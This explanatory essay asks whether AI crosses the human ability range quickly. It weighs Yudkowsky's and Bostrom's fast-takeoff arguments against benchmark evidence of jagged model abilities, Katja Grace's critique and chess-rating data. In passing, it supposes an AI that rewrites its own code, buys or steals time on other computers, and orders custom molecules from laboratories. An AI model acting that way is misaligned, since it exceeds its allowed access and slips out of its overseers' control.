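# The narrow human range and the jagged abilities of AI models

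## What are the human range and a jagged capability profile?

The human range is the span of performance from a weak or untrained person to the best human. It can refer to one skill, such as chess or translation, or to ability overall. Early theorists of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expected machines' overall ability to rise quickly from the level of a dull person to that of a genius, and expected machines to be strong in every field at once. The AI models of 2026 instead beat nearly everyone at some skills and lose to most people at others. Researchers call such a system jagged, meaning that its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from those of people.

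Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those early theorists, used to illustrate the older expectation by drawing a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near its left end, the last two almost at the same point. The long empty stretch to the right was for minds beyond any human. *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, reproduces the drawing.

Results from the autumn of 2026 are hard to place on that line. In August the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 unsolved problems that he considered significant and difficult. All were associated with Paul Erdős, who posed many such problems. The research organisation Epoch AI then gave several models one attempt at each. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and five when Epoch included further attempts, many with larger budgets.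 Two out of 68 is a low score, but nobody had solved any of these problems when Bloom chose them. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

The same model does badly on questions that most adults answer at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and short videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why a man stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% of them right. GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%, and 59.3% on a subset of 388 questions when it could use software tools to inspect the material again. Some of the gap arises because the researchers drafted 3,466 questions and kept only those on which every reviewer agreed, which raises the human score. But this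 selection does not obviously lower the model's score, and it probably doesn't explain the whole gap of nearly 40 points.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in November with 2,876 simpler visual questions, each of which three annotators had answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of them given three tries, and only 27.5% of those that involved counting. The choice of questions does work against the models here, because Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably. The result shows that there are thousands of questions that are easy for people and hard for models, but not how common such questions are in everyday life.

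Examples of this kind go out of date. Simple puzzle games used to be a common example. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, untrained people could solve all of them and every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The at-a-glance questions have held up better so far. On 22 October, the best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 55.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The contrast holds for models up to October 2026, but it may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2, the newer models that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) were comparing by 26 November in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

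### How models learn and how people test them

GPT-6 Astra is a language model, a neural network that takes in text (and, in this case, images) and produces text piece by piece. The network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network reads part of a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Because the collection includes chemistry, recipes, court rulings and much else, a single network learns something about all of them.

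Later training often includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks whether each one has the right final number, passes the code's tests, or gives a valid proof. The training program then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the ones that passed more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because these checks are easy to write.

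To find out what a model can do, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score depends on the rule as well as the tasks. FrontierMath Erdős counts a problem as solved only if the model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That makes false positives very unlikely, but a model could in principle find a proof, fail to write it in Lean, and get no credit for the problem. Lean proofs can also be very long. Epoch AI cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

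ARC-AGI-3's scoring is harsh in another way because it penalizes extra moves. The score for a level is the number of moves a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared, so a model that finishes in 100 moves where the human took 10 gets 1%. The 62.7% above is therefore not the share of games that GPT-6 Astra won.

The two scores also allow different numbers of attempts. Su and colleagues count a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is right. Each solved question therefore had one to three correct attempts, so a score of 65.6% could mean that anywhere from about 22% to 65.6% of individual attempts were right. The 53.6% on the at-a-glance questions is a single-attempt score, so you could learn very little about which test is harder by comparing the two figures.

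A human baseline is the human score against which researchers compare a model. Baselines vary at least as much as scoring rules do. For the at-a-glance questions, the baseline is the score of twenty annotators, who needed no special knowledge but were not a random sample of adults. For ARC-AGI-3, as The Decoder explains, it is the score of the second-best of ten first-time players on each game, so it represents a good beginner rather than an average one. FrontierMath Erdős has no human baseline. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, but this tally can't serve as a human score because it includes solutions by anyone, inside or outside Epoch, with or without AI.

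The term "human-level" means little without a specified comparison group, because changing the group can reverse the verdict. For example, a model that solves half the problems on a hard mathematics contest is far above average adults, most of whom would solve none, but mediocre compared with past medallists.

With a baseline in place for each of several skills, the scores together make up a capability profile. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest two natural baselines, a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and they make a point that is easy to miss. People are uneven too. Nobody is equally good at everything, and even averages over large groups have their highs and lows. So Morris and colleagues count a model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern departs from the human one. A system that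 was worse than people by the same margin at every skill would be perfectly smooth, and so would one that was better by the same margin at every skill. Jaggedness is about the shape of the profile and leaves its height open. (They also compress the shape into a single number, a jaggedness index.)

### Three claims in one picture

Yudkowsky's drawing belongs to a view that he, Nick Bostrom and others held before about 2015, which can go by the name of the classical picture. It contains three claims, which people often run together:

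- The narrowness claim: the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is small on the scale of possible minds.
- The speed claim: AI will therefore cross the human range in a short time.
- The generality claim: one system will be capable across domains, and its abilities will rise together.

The claims in the set don't have to be accepted together, although the "therefore" in the speed claim suggests they do. A toy example shows this with just two skills, translation and bicycle repair, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 that covers every possible level of performance. The crossing time for a skill is the number of years AI takes to go from beginner level to above the best human. It equals the width of the human range divided by the points AI gains per year.

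| The only true claim | Where people score on both skills | What AI does | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowness | 100 to 110 | A translation program gains half a point a year; no program learns repair | 20 years for translation, never for repair |
| Speed | 100 to 700 | A translation program gains 600 points in a year; ten years later a separate program does the same for repair | 1 year for each skill |
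| Generality | 100 to 700 | One system gains 20 points a year on both skills | 30 years for both |

"Short" is vague, so the table treats one year as short and twenty years as long, but the exact figures don't matter. The time it takes to cross a range depends on the speed of progress as well as the range's width. Neither the width nor the crossing time determines whether one machine crosses the range on every skill or a different machine crosses it on each.

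The generality claim has two parts, that a single system covers very different domains and that its abilities in them rise together. The first can be true without the second. GPT-6 Astra works on Erdős problems and also answers questions about parked cars, but its scores in those domains are far apart.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The speed claim is about crossing the human range, which starts earlier, at beginner level, and ends at the level of the best human. If AI spent decades within the human range and then far surpassed it within months, takeoff would be fast but the speed claim would be false. AI could also go quickly from beginner to champion and then improve slowly.

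### What "level" means

These arguments all depend on the idea that minds have a level that can be marked on a line. The word "level" has at least three meanings in them.

Two minds can be at nearby levels in the sense that their brains have a similar design. Yudkowsky uses this sense when he calls the distance between the village idiot and Einstein tiny "in the space of brain designs". He points out that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that the differences between them are minor tuning compared with how much either differs from a chimpanzee. "Level" can also mean performance on tasks, which is what benchmarks try to measure, or how much research, data and computing developers need to build the system.

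Two systems can be similar in design but not in ability, or the reverse. For example, a long course of reinforcement learning changes the values of a pretrained language model's weights but not its layers or the number of weights, yet the later version may be far better at hard mathematics problems. A chess program and a grandmaster can have the same rating while sharing almost nothing in how they work.

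Performance is not a reliable guide to engineering effort either. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, and engineers built one long before any machine could describe a photograph. Benchmark percentages are especially misleading about effort. GPT-6 Astra would have to gain 39.5 points to match people on the at-a-glance questions, but we can't tell from that figure whether the work would take six months or ten years, or whether the last ten points would take more effort than all the others.

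Performance is also hard to place on a single line, because a capability profile is a list of numbers and someone has to decide how much each skill counts. GPT-6 Astra lands near Einstein if research mathematics counts heavily, but to the left of most adults if the weight goes to judging gaps between parked cars. Design and effort don't have this problem, or at least not so obviously, but they are much harder to measure.

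The ambiguity matters most when narrowness is used to predict speed. Yudkowsky argues from brain design that the human range is narrow, but how long developers will need to cross it depends on effort. The prediction therefore needs an extra premise, that a small difference in design takes little effort to produce. This would be plausible if developers built minds by adjusting a human brain, since a developer who had built a village idiot would already have nearly all the parts of an Einstein. But developers of language models do not start from the brain, and their systems need not pass the village idiot on the way to Einstein.

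## Why was AI expected to pass quickly from dull human to genius?

*My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, opens with a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. He thought people use this scale in everyday life because the only minds they deal with socially are human. He drew his line with the mouse and the chimpanzee to correct it.

At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter rejected the correction and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right" of the longer line. Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to science fiction. At twelve he had come across the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, next to which no human looks impressive. He admitted that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. But even if planet-sized minds are possible, they only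 show that a mind could be far more intelligent than Einstein's. Hofstadter could accept that and still think that Einstein is further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky needed the argument from brains to answer that point.

### The argument from shared brains

The essay lists brain parts that Einstein and the village idiot share. Yudkowsky (2006) had already explained why they must share them, in a draft of the chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. If a complex organ needs ten independent genes, each present in half the population, only one animal in 1,024 has all ten. The organ then almost never works, so natural selection has little to favour. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species has nearly all of it, which is why one robin may have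 smoother feathers than another but both have wings.

This makes it very unlikely that Einstein had some intricate piece of brain machinery that other people lack. But we can't infer from this how much the remaining small differences affect performance. The researcher Katja Grace later objected that very similar brains can perform very differently.

Readers raised a version of this problem when the essay first appeared as a blog post. Anna Salamon suggested in the comments that there were two scales, one for the effort of designing a mind and one for what the mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky agreed that they were different, but he didn't expect them to diverge as much as his critics thought. Later retellings were less careful to separate the two. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes the gap between an average person and Einstein as trivial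 compared with the gap between mice and chimps on any objective measure, including evolutionary work, number of neurons and performance on tasks.

### Chimpanzees

Humans have about three times as much brain as chimpanzees and about six times as much prefrontal cortex, according to Yudkowsky's chapter. He considered these small increases in hardware, yet only humans build skyscrapers. He also thought that natural selection had acted on the brains of human ancestors at a fairly steady rate for millions of years. Then, a few tens of thousands of years ago, their intelligence crossed some threshold and its practical effects grew enormously. An AI's abilities might leap in the same way, even if its developers were improving it steadily.

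Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, added an argument based on the timing of these changes. If each further gain in intelligence needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. In a footnote he calls this version "incredibly oversimplified", though he says a slightly less simple analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. *New report*, which announced the paper, gives the related example of hominid brains, which kept growing. This suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring was getting better.

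So the chimpanzee comparison is some evidence that intelligence doesn't get steeply harder to improve. But it also weakens the case for the drawing. If a modest change in the brain made skyscrapers possible, then small differences in design can have huge effects, and the similarity between Einstein's brain and the village idiot's is only weak evidence that the two perform at a similar level. Yudkowsky could answer that humans differ from chimpanzees in their machinery and from each other only in tuning. However, he also stresses that brain architecture changed continuously as modern humans evolved, which makes it hard to separate tuning from new machinery.

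The comparison also gives no timetable for AI. The passage from caves to skyscrapers, which he calls a "blink of an evolutionary eye", took tens of thousands of years.

### Machines that design machines

The other main reason to expect a fast transition came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

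Yudkowsky framed this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much further improvement a mind gets back from the effort it puts into improving itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which he notes is a simple example and not evidence about AI. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produced by splitting atoms. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten, and if k is one or more, the total grows without limit.

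The 2013 paper gives an argument for each possibility. The argument for a low k is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step of progress. Suppose that w units of work produce log(w) units of improvement, and that the machine adds this gain to its next effort, which then produces log(w + log(w)). Starting from 1,000 units of work and using natural logarithms, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so self-improvement has practically stopped by the third round.

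The case for a k slightly above one comes from the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries. On this view, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI would speed up growth gradually. Yudkowsky himself argues for a much higher k, on the grounds that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. They invented farming, science and computers, but none of these let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

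The argument that self-improvement could feed on itself is reasonable, but a k above one doesn't by itself make the process fast. Enrico Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. Without that dependence, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The delay between rounds matters just as much for AI. If k were 1.0006 and each round of improvement took a day, the rate of improvement would double in a little over three years. If each round took a week because the AI had to run long experiments, doubling would take about 22 years.

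Self-improvement is also a better argument for a fast takeoff beyond the best humans than for a fast passage from dull human to genius. A machine at the village idiot's level can't do AI research, so it can't improve itself in the way Good described. Human developers have to improve it until it can, and by then it may already have crossed most of the human range, at least in that skill. The prediction of fast progress through the lower part of the range therefore depends mainly on the claim that the human range is narrow.

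### Weeks or hours

*My Childhood Role Model* doesn't say how long any of this would take. It measures what Yudkowsky calls "brain-design-distance", and the closest it comes to a timetable is a calculation meant to show how inefficiently humans use their brains. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month.

Yudkowsky does give a duration in the chapter he had drafted in 2006. He imagines an "AI arrow" creeping along the scale past mice and chimpanzees. Everyone still calls AI dumb because it can't speak fluently or write scientific papers, and then the arrow goes from below the village idiot to above Einstein in a month or so. The arrow never speeds up, so the leap is partly an illusion created by how humans mark the scale. He adds that he doesn't find this exact scenario plausible, mostly because he doesn't expect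 self-improvement to move at a steady creep.

Yudkowsky committed himself more firmly in a debate with Hanson in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected a "fast, local increase in capability", by which he meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around, so his claim is about takeoff, and crossing the human range is at most the first part of that.

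Hanson asked why this would happen to AI when it had not happened to other tools that improve each other. Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968, had planned to use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build even better ones. He understood the technology unusually well, but his team never came close to taking over anything. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky replied that the important variable was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and that this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't. The distinction is fair, but Yudkowsky didn't quantify it. A reader of his post *Hard Takeoff* complained that without quantitative predictions, Yudkowsky couldn't say that the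 process might take an hour or a day "but not six months".

Other writers were vaguer. Good gave no timescale in his famous paragraph. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarize him as predicting that machines would leave human intelligence behind "quickly", and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote "fairly rapidly". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later put Yudkowsky's expectation at a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. The upper end of that range overlaps with a soft takeoff, which LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines as lasting years or decades.

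Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the drawing to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and linked its distances more explicitly to time. He argued that building a machine with the general ability of a village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. In his account, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. The similarity between human brains is then a reason to expect low recalcitrance between the village idiot and Einstein. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries.

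Slate Star Codex inferred from this picture that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

### One system for everything

Good defined his machine as capable in every field. Yudkowsky expected a machine to have broad abilities because of how humans evolved. Evolution selected people for chasing deer, throwing spears and arguing over who gets the meat, not for physics, yet people do physics with the same brain. He inferred that humans have a general ability to handle tasks their ancestors never met. A machine with an equally general learning method could learn any subject, given suitable material, and improving the method would help with every subject at once.

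He distinguished this ability from the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor describes differences between people, which he compared to differences of a millimetre in height among giants. General intelligence is what all humans have and mice lack. He warned that anyone who confuses the two will picture AI as "book-smarts-in-a-box", good at chess or abstract mathematics but not at persuading people or planning far ahead. In 2013, Yudkowsky described an intelligence explosion in which a single AI improves its own code, works out how proteins fold, and orders custom molecules from laboratories by email, whereas Hanson expected many specialised systems.

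Human history makes it plausible that one learning method can cover very different fields, but it is weaker evidence that ability in those fields will rise together. Read the Sequences includes Yudkowsky's own counterexample: the brain that learned physics needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. A general learner can therefore be very bad at particular things. Yudkowsky also wrote in the chapter that two AI designs may be less alike than a person and a petunia. If so, there was little reason to expect a machine to have the same weak spots as us.

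### What one should have seen

If the human range is narrow in performance, people's scores should fall within a small part of the scale on tasks where it is possible to score far below the worst human and far above the best. If it is narrow in effort, developers who have built an AI at the level of a village idiot should already have done nearly all the work of building one at the level of Einstein.

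If the speed claim is right, there should be very few systems of middling human ability. AI would look dumb for decades and then pass everybody within a release or two, leaving companies little time to build and sell anything in between. Several years of models that beat an average adult but lose to experts would be evidence against this. They would be much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast of a leap in "weeks or hours", because he expected it around the time that AI became capable of AI research. AI could approach that point slowly and still improve suddenly once it got there, which makes his forecast hard to test in advance.

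If the generality claim is true, a system that can design better AI should also be good at persuasion, biology and long-term planning, and a better learning method should raise all of its scores relative to people's. It would be surprising if a model could prove new theorems but couldn't tell whether a car fits between two other cars.

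## Does the similarity of human brains show that the human range is narrow?

Yudkowsky argued that the human range is narrow because the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same brain design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, agrees that human brains are very similar, but denies that this means AI will pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

Grace asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, which can't yet keep up with the slowest of them. A slow car in the yard may just be a fast car with a broken fuel tank. It already contains almost all the design work that a fast car needs, and someone could repair it in an afternoon. Your car contains hardly any of that work, even when it moves at the same speed, and she suggests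 that the rest might take two centuries. The similarity of the cars in the yard is therefore no reason to expect yours to be fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

An AI that performs as badly as a severely impaired person may be in the same position as the homemade car. Grace also gives the more extreme example of dead people, whose brains can closely resemble living ones. AI overtook dead people years ago, but this was no sign that it was about to overtake the living. A defender could reasonably reply that the comparison should include only healthy brains, but healthy brains can have small faults too, and the argument about design effort applies equally to small and large faults.

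Yudkowsky's own argument from evolution supports Grace here. If nearly every human has nearly all of the complex machinery, then even the village idiot has machinery that evolution has already built and that AI developers who start from something else have not.

The argument from shared parts also proves too much. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky's essay first appeared, pointed out that mice also have the brain parts on Yudkowsky's list, so even a mouse is close to Einstein in the space of brain designs. The mouse example weakens Yudkowsky's point in the same way as the chimpanzee comparison, although the reader thought it strengthened the point.

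AI might still cross the human range quickly. Developers might build an excellent system with one bad bug, and fixing the bug could take it from dull to brilliant in a day. Grace argues only that we can't learn from human brains whether AI will improve that suddenly.

### Why people would differ anyway

Grace's second argument is that we should expect people to vary in intelligence however hard intelligence is to design. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. Suppose that each child has on average one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and that selection removes 1% of all such mutations per generation. The average then settles at 100 per person, because at that point selection removes one mutation for each new one. By chance, some people would have 80 and others 120, so they would differ in ability.

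The numbers are invented, but they show that the variation depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does. The calculation doesn't include the difficulty of designing a better brain. Grace allows that the variation would still be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. That relation is doubtful. As AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts it, breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random piece would make it better.

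The argument would be weaker if harmful mutations caused little of the variation and, say, common gene variants caused most of it. Grace acknowledges that knowing more about the causes could support a stronger conclusion, and AI Impacts, the research project that published her essay, gives two examples. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would probably not be very hard to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, larger AI systems might improve a lot too.

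### How widely people differ in performance

The human range could still be narrow in performance, whether or not it is narrow in effort. AI Impacts argues that it is wide compared with the range of performance below it. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, who were also the largest group. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

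Some of these gaps are probably smaller than they would be across the whole population, because they compare people from select groups. Shockley compared only scientists, and people who enter the Putnam are presumably much better at mathematics than most. But AI Impacts also warns that it isn't clear how common such large gaps are, or how much of them comes from general mental ability. Training, non-cognitive skills and a mixture of unrelated talents could all contribute.

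AI might cross even a wide range of human performance quickly if differences in training explain most of that range. If a mediocre mathematician differs from a great one mainly in years of practice, for example, a machine that learns as well as the mediocre one might close the gap by practising around the clock.

There is also some evidence of a narrow range. The psychologist David Wechsler argued in 1935 that, for abilities with an absolute unit of measurement, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst. Shockley's factor of ten doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a modest difference in ability can produce a large difference in output. Suppose that a scientific result requires six steps, and one researcher has a 90% chance of completing each step while another has a 60% chance. The first is only one and a half times as likely to complete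 any given step, but about 11 times as likely to complete all six (about 53% compared with 5%).

We could say that these researchers are close in ability and that small differences in ability have large effects, or we could define ability by output and say that they are far apart. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so we can't use productivity data to decide which is right. But if we call the gap small by the first definition, we can't assume that it takes little time to cross.

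### The same chess players on two scales

Chess skill is measured better than most skills. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64% in a match, counting a draw as half a win. The ratio of the stronger player's score to the weaker player's is then about 1.78 to 1. This ratio multiplies by the same factor with each further 100 points, so a lead of 400 points gives a ratio of 10 to 1.

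AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800. The second figure still fits the top-rated player. Magnus Carlsen led the December 2026 list of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) with 2,804, according to Report's *FIDE reytinqi* (2026). (He was not the champion. Gukesh Dommaraju, who held the title in November, had 2,710 and ranked 26th, as Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026) reported.)

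The testing group CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast chess in May. If the median player has a rating of 1,000, which is only a rough guess, Carlsen is 1,804 points above the median and Stockfish is 988 points above Carlsen, so most of the distance from the median player to the best program lies within the human range.

The second gap is uncertain because CCRL's programs play each other rather than people, so their ratings are not on FIDE's scale. The ratings also vary between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,829 in one variant of chess and 4,093 in another. Even the highest of these figures would put the program only 1,289 points above Carlsen. The choice of median player matters more. With the May figure, Carlsen is closer to the program than to the median player only if the median is below about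 1,816. That seems likely if the median is taken over everyone who knows the rules, but less certain if it is taken over people who play in tournaments.

The result also depends on using Elo. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from the university's centre for technology policy, describes an alternative called ExpElo, which turns differences between ratings into ratios. One way to do this is to raise 10 to the power of the Elo rating divided by 400. ExpElo predicts exactly the same results as Elo, but it produces a very different drawing:

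| | Elo | ExpElo |
|---|---|---|
| Median player (assumed) | 1,000 | 316 |
| Carlsen | 2,804 | about 10 million |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3,792 | about 3 billion |
| Carlsen's position on the line from median player to Stockfish | 65% of the way | 0.3% of the way |

The median player and Carlsen are almost at the same point on the ExpElo line, and the rest of the line is empty, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. Plotting the same play in Elo makes the human range take up most of the line.

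Princeton CITP prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width in Elo points. I think a better reason is that a drawing places gaps side by side, so equal improvements should take up equal lengths. A 100-point Elo gain is the same length anywhere on the Elo scale, but on ExpElo it is about 32,000 times longer for Carlsen than for the median player. Equal improvements in results may still take unequal effort.

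One of Princeton CITP's readers objected that we only know how the players rank, so any numbers we give them are arbitrary. The reply was that many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images that a program labels wrongly. But even a natural measure leaves a choice of scale, since a fall in errors from 2% to 1% can be counted as a gain of one percentage point or as a halving.

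Intelligence as a whole is even harder to put on a scale, because people may not agree on how to rank minds. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order. Yudkowsky's drawing also requires the distances between minds to be meaningful.

### Could humans be that far beyond other animals?

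Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, had found Yudkowsky's drawing convincing. He decided it didn't fit the evidence when he saw Grace's data, in which computers took decades to get from mediocre to excellent human performance in one field after another. But he thought mutations left too much unexplained. Even if they accounted for differences between people, he thought the gap between a mouse and an average person was surely still immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

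Alexander considered whether chess might be misleading because brains did not evolve for it. He compared the brain to a powerful gaming computer that can only run Minecraft. A calculator that a child built there out of blocks would be very slow, however fast the computer was. If playing chess is like that, bad players may be near the bottom of the possible range because they use so little of their brain's power. His counterexample was driving, which relies on seeing and moving, things brains did evolve for. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. I don't think this counts for much, since the bad drivers he mentions are untrained or drunk, and a drunk driver is a good example of Grace's broken rocket car.

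Another possibility was that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. Alexander found it surprising that the average would land inside the human range so often. A commenter suggested that we don't hold contests between people and computers when one side has no chance, as in filling in spreadsheets. This seems right to me, and it means the famous contests are a biased sample of skills.

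Alexander's boldest suggestion was that the human range is enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The average person is so far above the chimpanzee on this scale that even a badly impaired human still outscores it. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept gaining four points a year, it would reach the village idiot's after 12.5 years and Einstein's after 50, so it would take 37.5 years to get from one to the other.

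These scores are made up, and the real measurements Alexander tried don't settle the question. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (five units against two). In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. Alexander says the gap within the human sample is about the same as the gap between its smallest brain and a chimpanzee's, but it is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against at least 550. Brain volume is also a weak guide to intelligence.

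A wide human range would still leave some cause for concern. Alexander argued that if evolution gave humans such a large advantage over chimpanzees in a short time, then intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He admitted that this didn't match the AI of 2017, when improving chess programs and self-driving cars still took a lot of work.

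### The room above Einstein

Some defenders of the drawing think its critics have missed the point. They take Yudkowsky to mean that we can learn little about how much smarter a mind could be from the differences in intelligence we are used to. The essay on Read the Sequences partly supports this reading, since it calls the everyday scale "parochial".

Grace's objection doesn't affect that claim, and AI Impacts doesn't dispute it. AI Impacts compares the human range with the space below it and doesn't consider how far the space above extends. Humans could take up most of the distance from a rock to Einstein and still be near the low end of a much longer scale.

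The space above the human range can also be small for a particular skill. Princeton CITP cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect chess at a rating of around 3,600, only about 800 points above Carlsen. The reasoning is that a program that rarely makes mistakes can't be far below perfection. If it plays perfectly in half of its games, it will score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so it is at most about 200 points behind. The estimate may be too low, and nothing similar is known for science or persuasion, so chess is weak evidence about minds in general.

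But if the drawing shows only that there is room above Einstein, it doesn't support the claim that AI will get from the village idiot to Einstein quickly. This reading also leaves out part of what Yudkowsky believed, because in 2025 he agreed that he had been wrong about how long that would take. Someone who claims only that there is room above Einstein can still expect AI to go far beyond us, but has no reason to be surprised if it first spends forty years in the human range.

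## How long has AI taken to cross the human range in single skills?

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several skills, mostly games, in short case studies. Its researchers set the beginner's level separately for each skill, and some of their dates are based on very little evidence.

### Board games, poker and StarCraft

Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program with a beginner's Elo rating of 800 to 1957. That date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source, and another unsourced graph shows a program above 1,000 around 1950. The paper puts the end of the crossing in 2006, when Rybka, rated 2,902, became the first program to exceed the highest rating any human had reached. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov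 as the end date, because a weaker player can win a short match. The crossing took about 49 years, or 40 if counted to Deep Blue's win.

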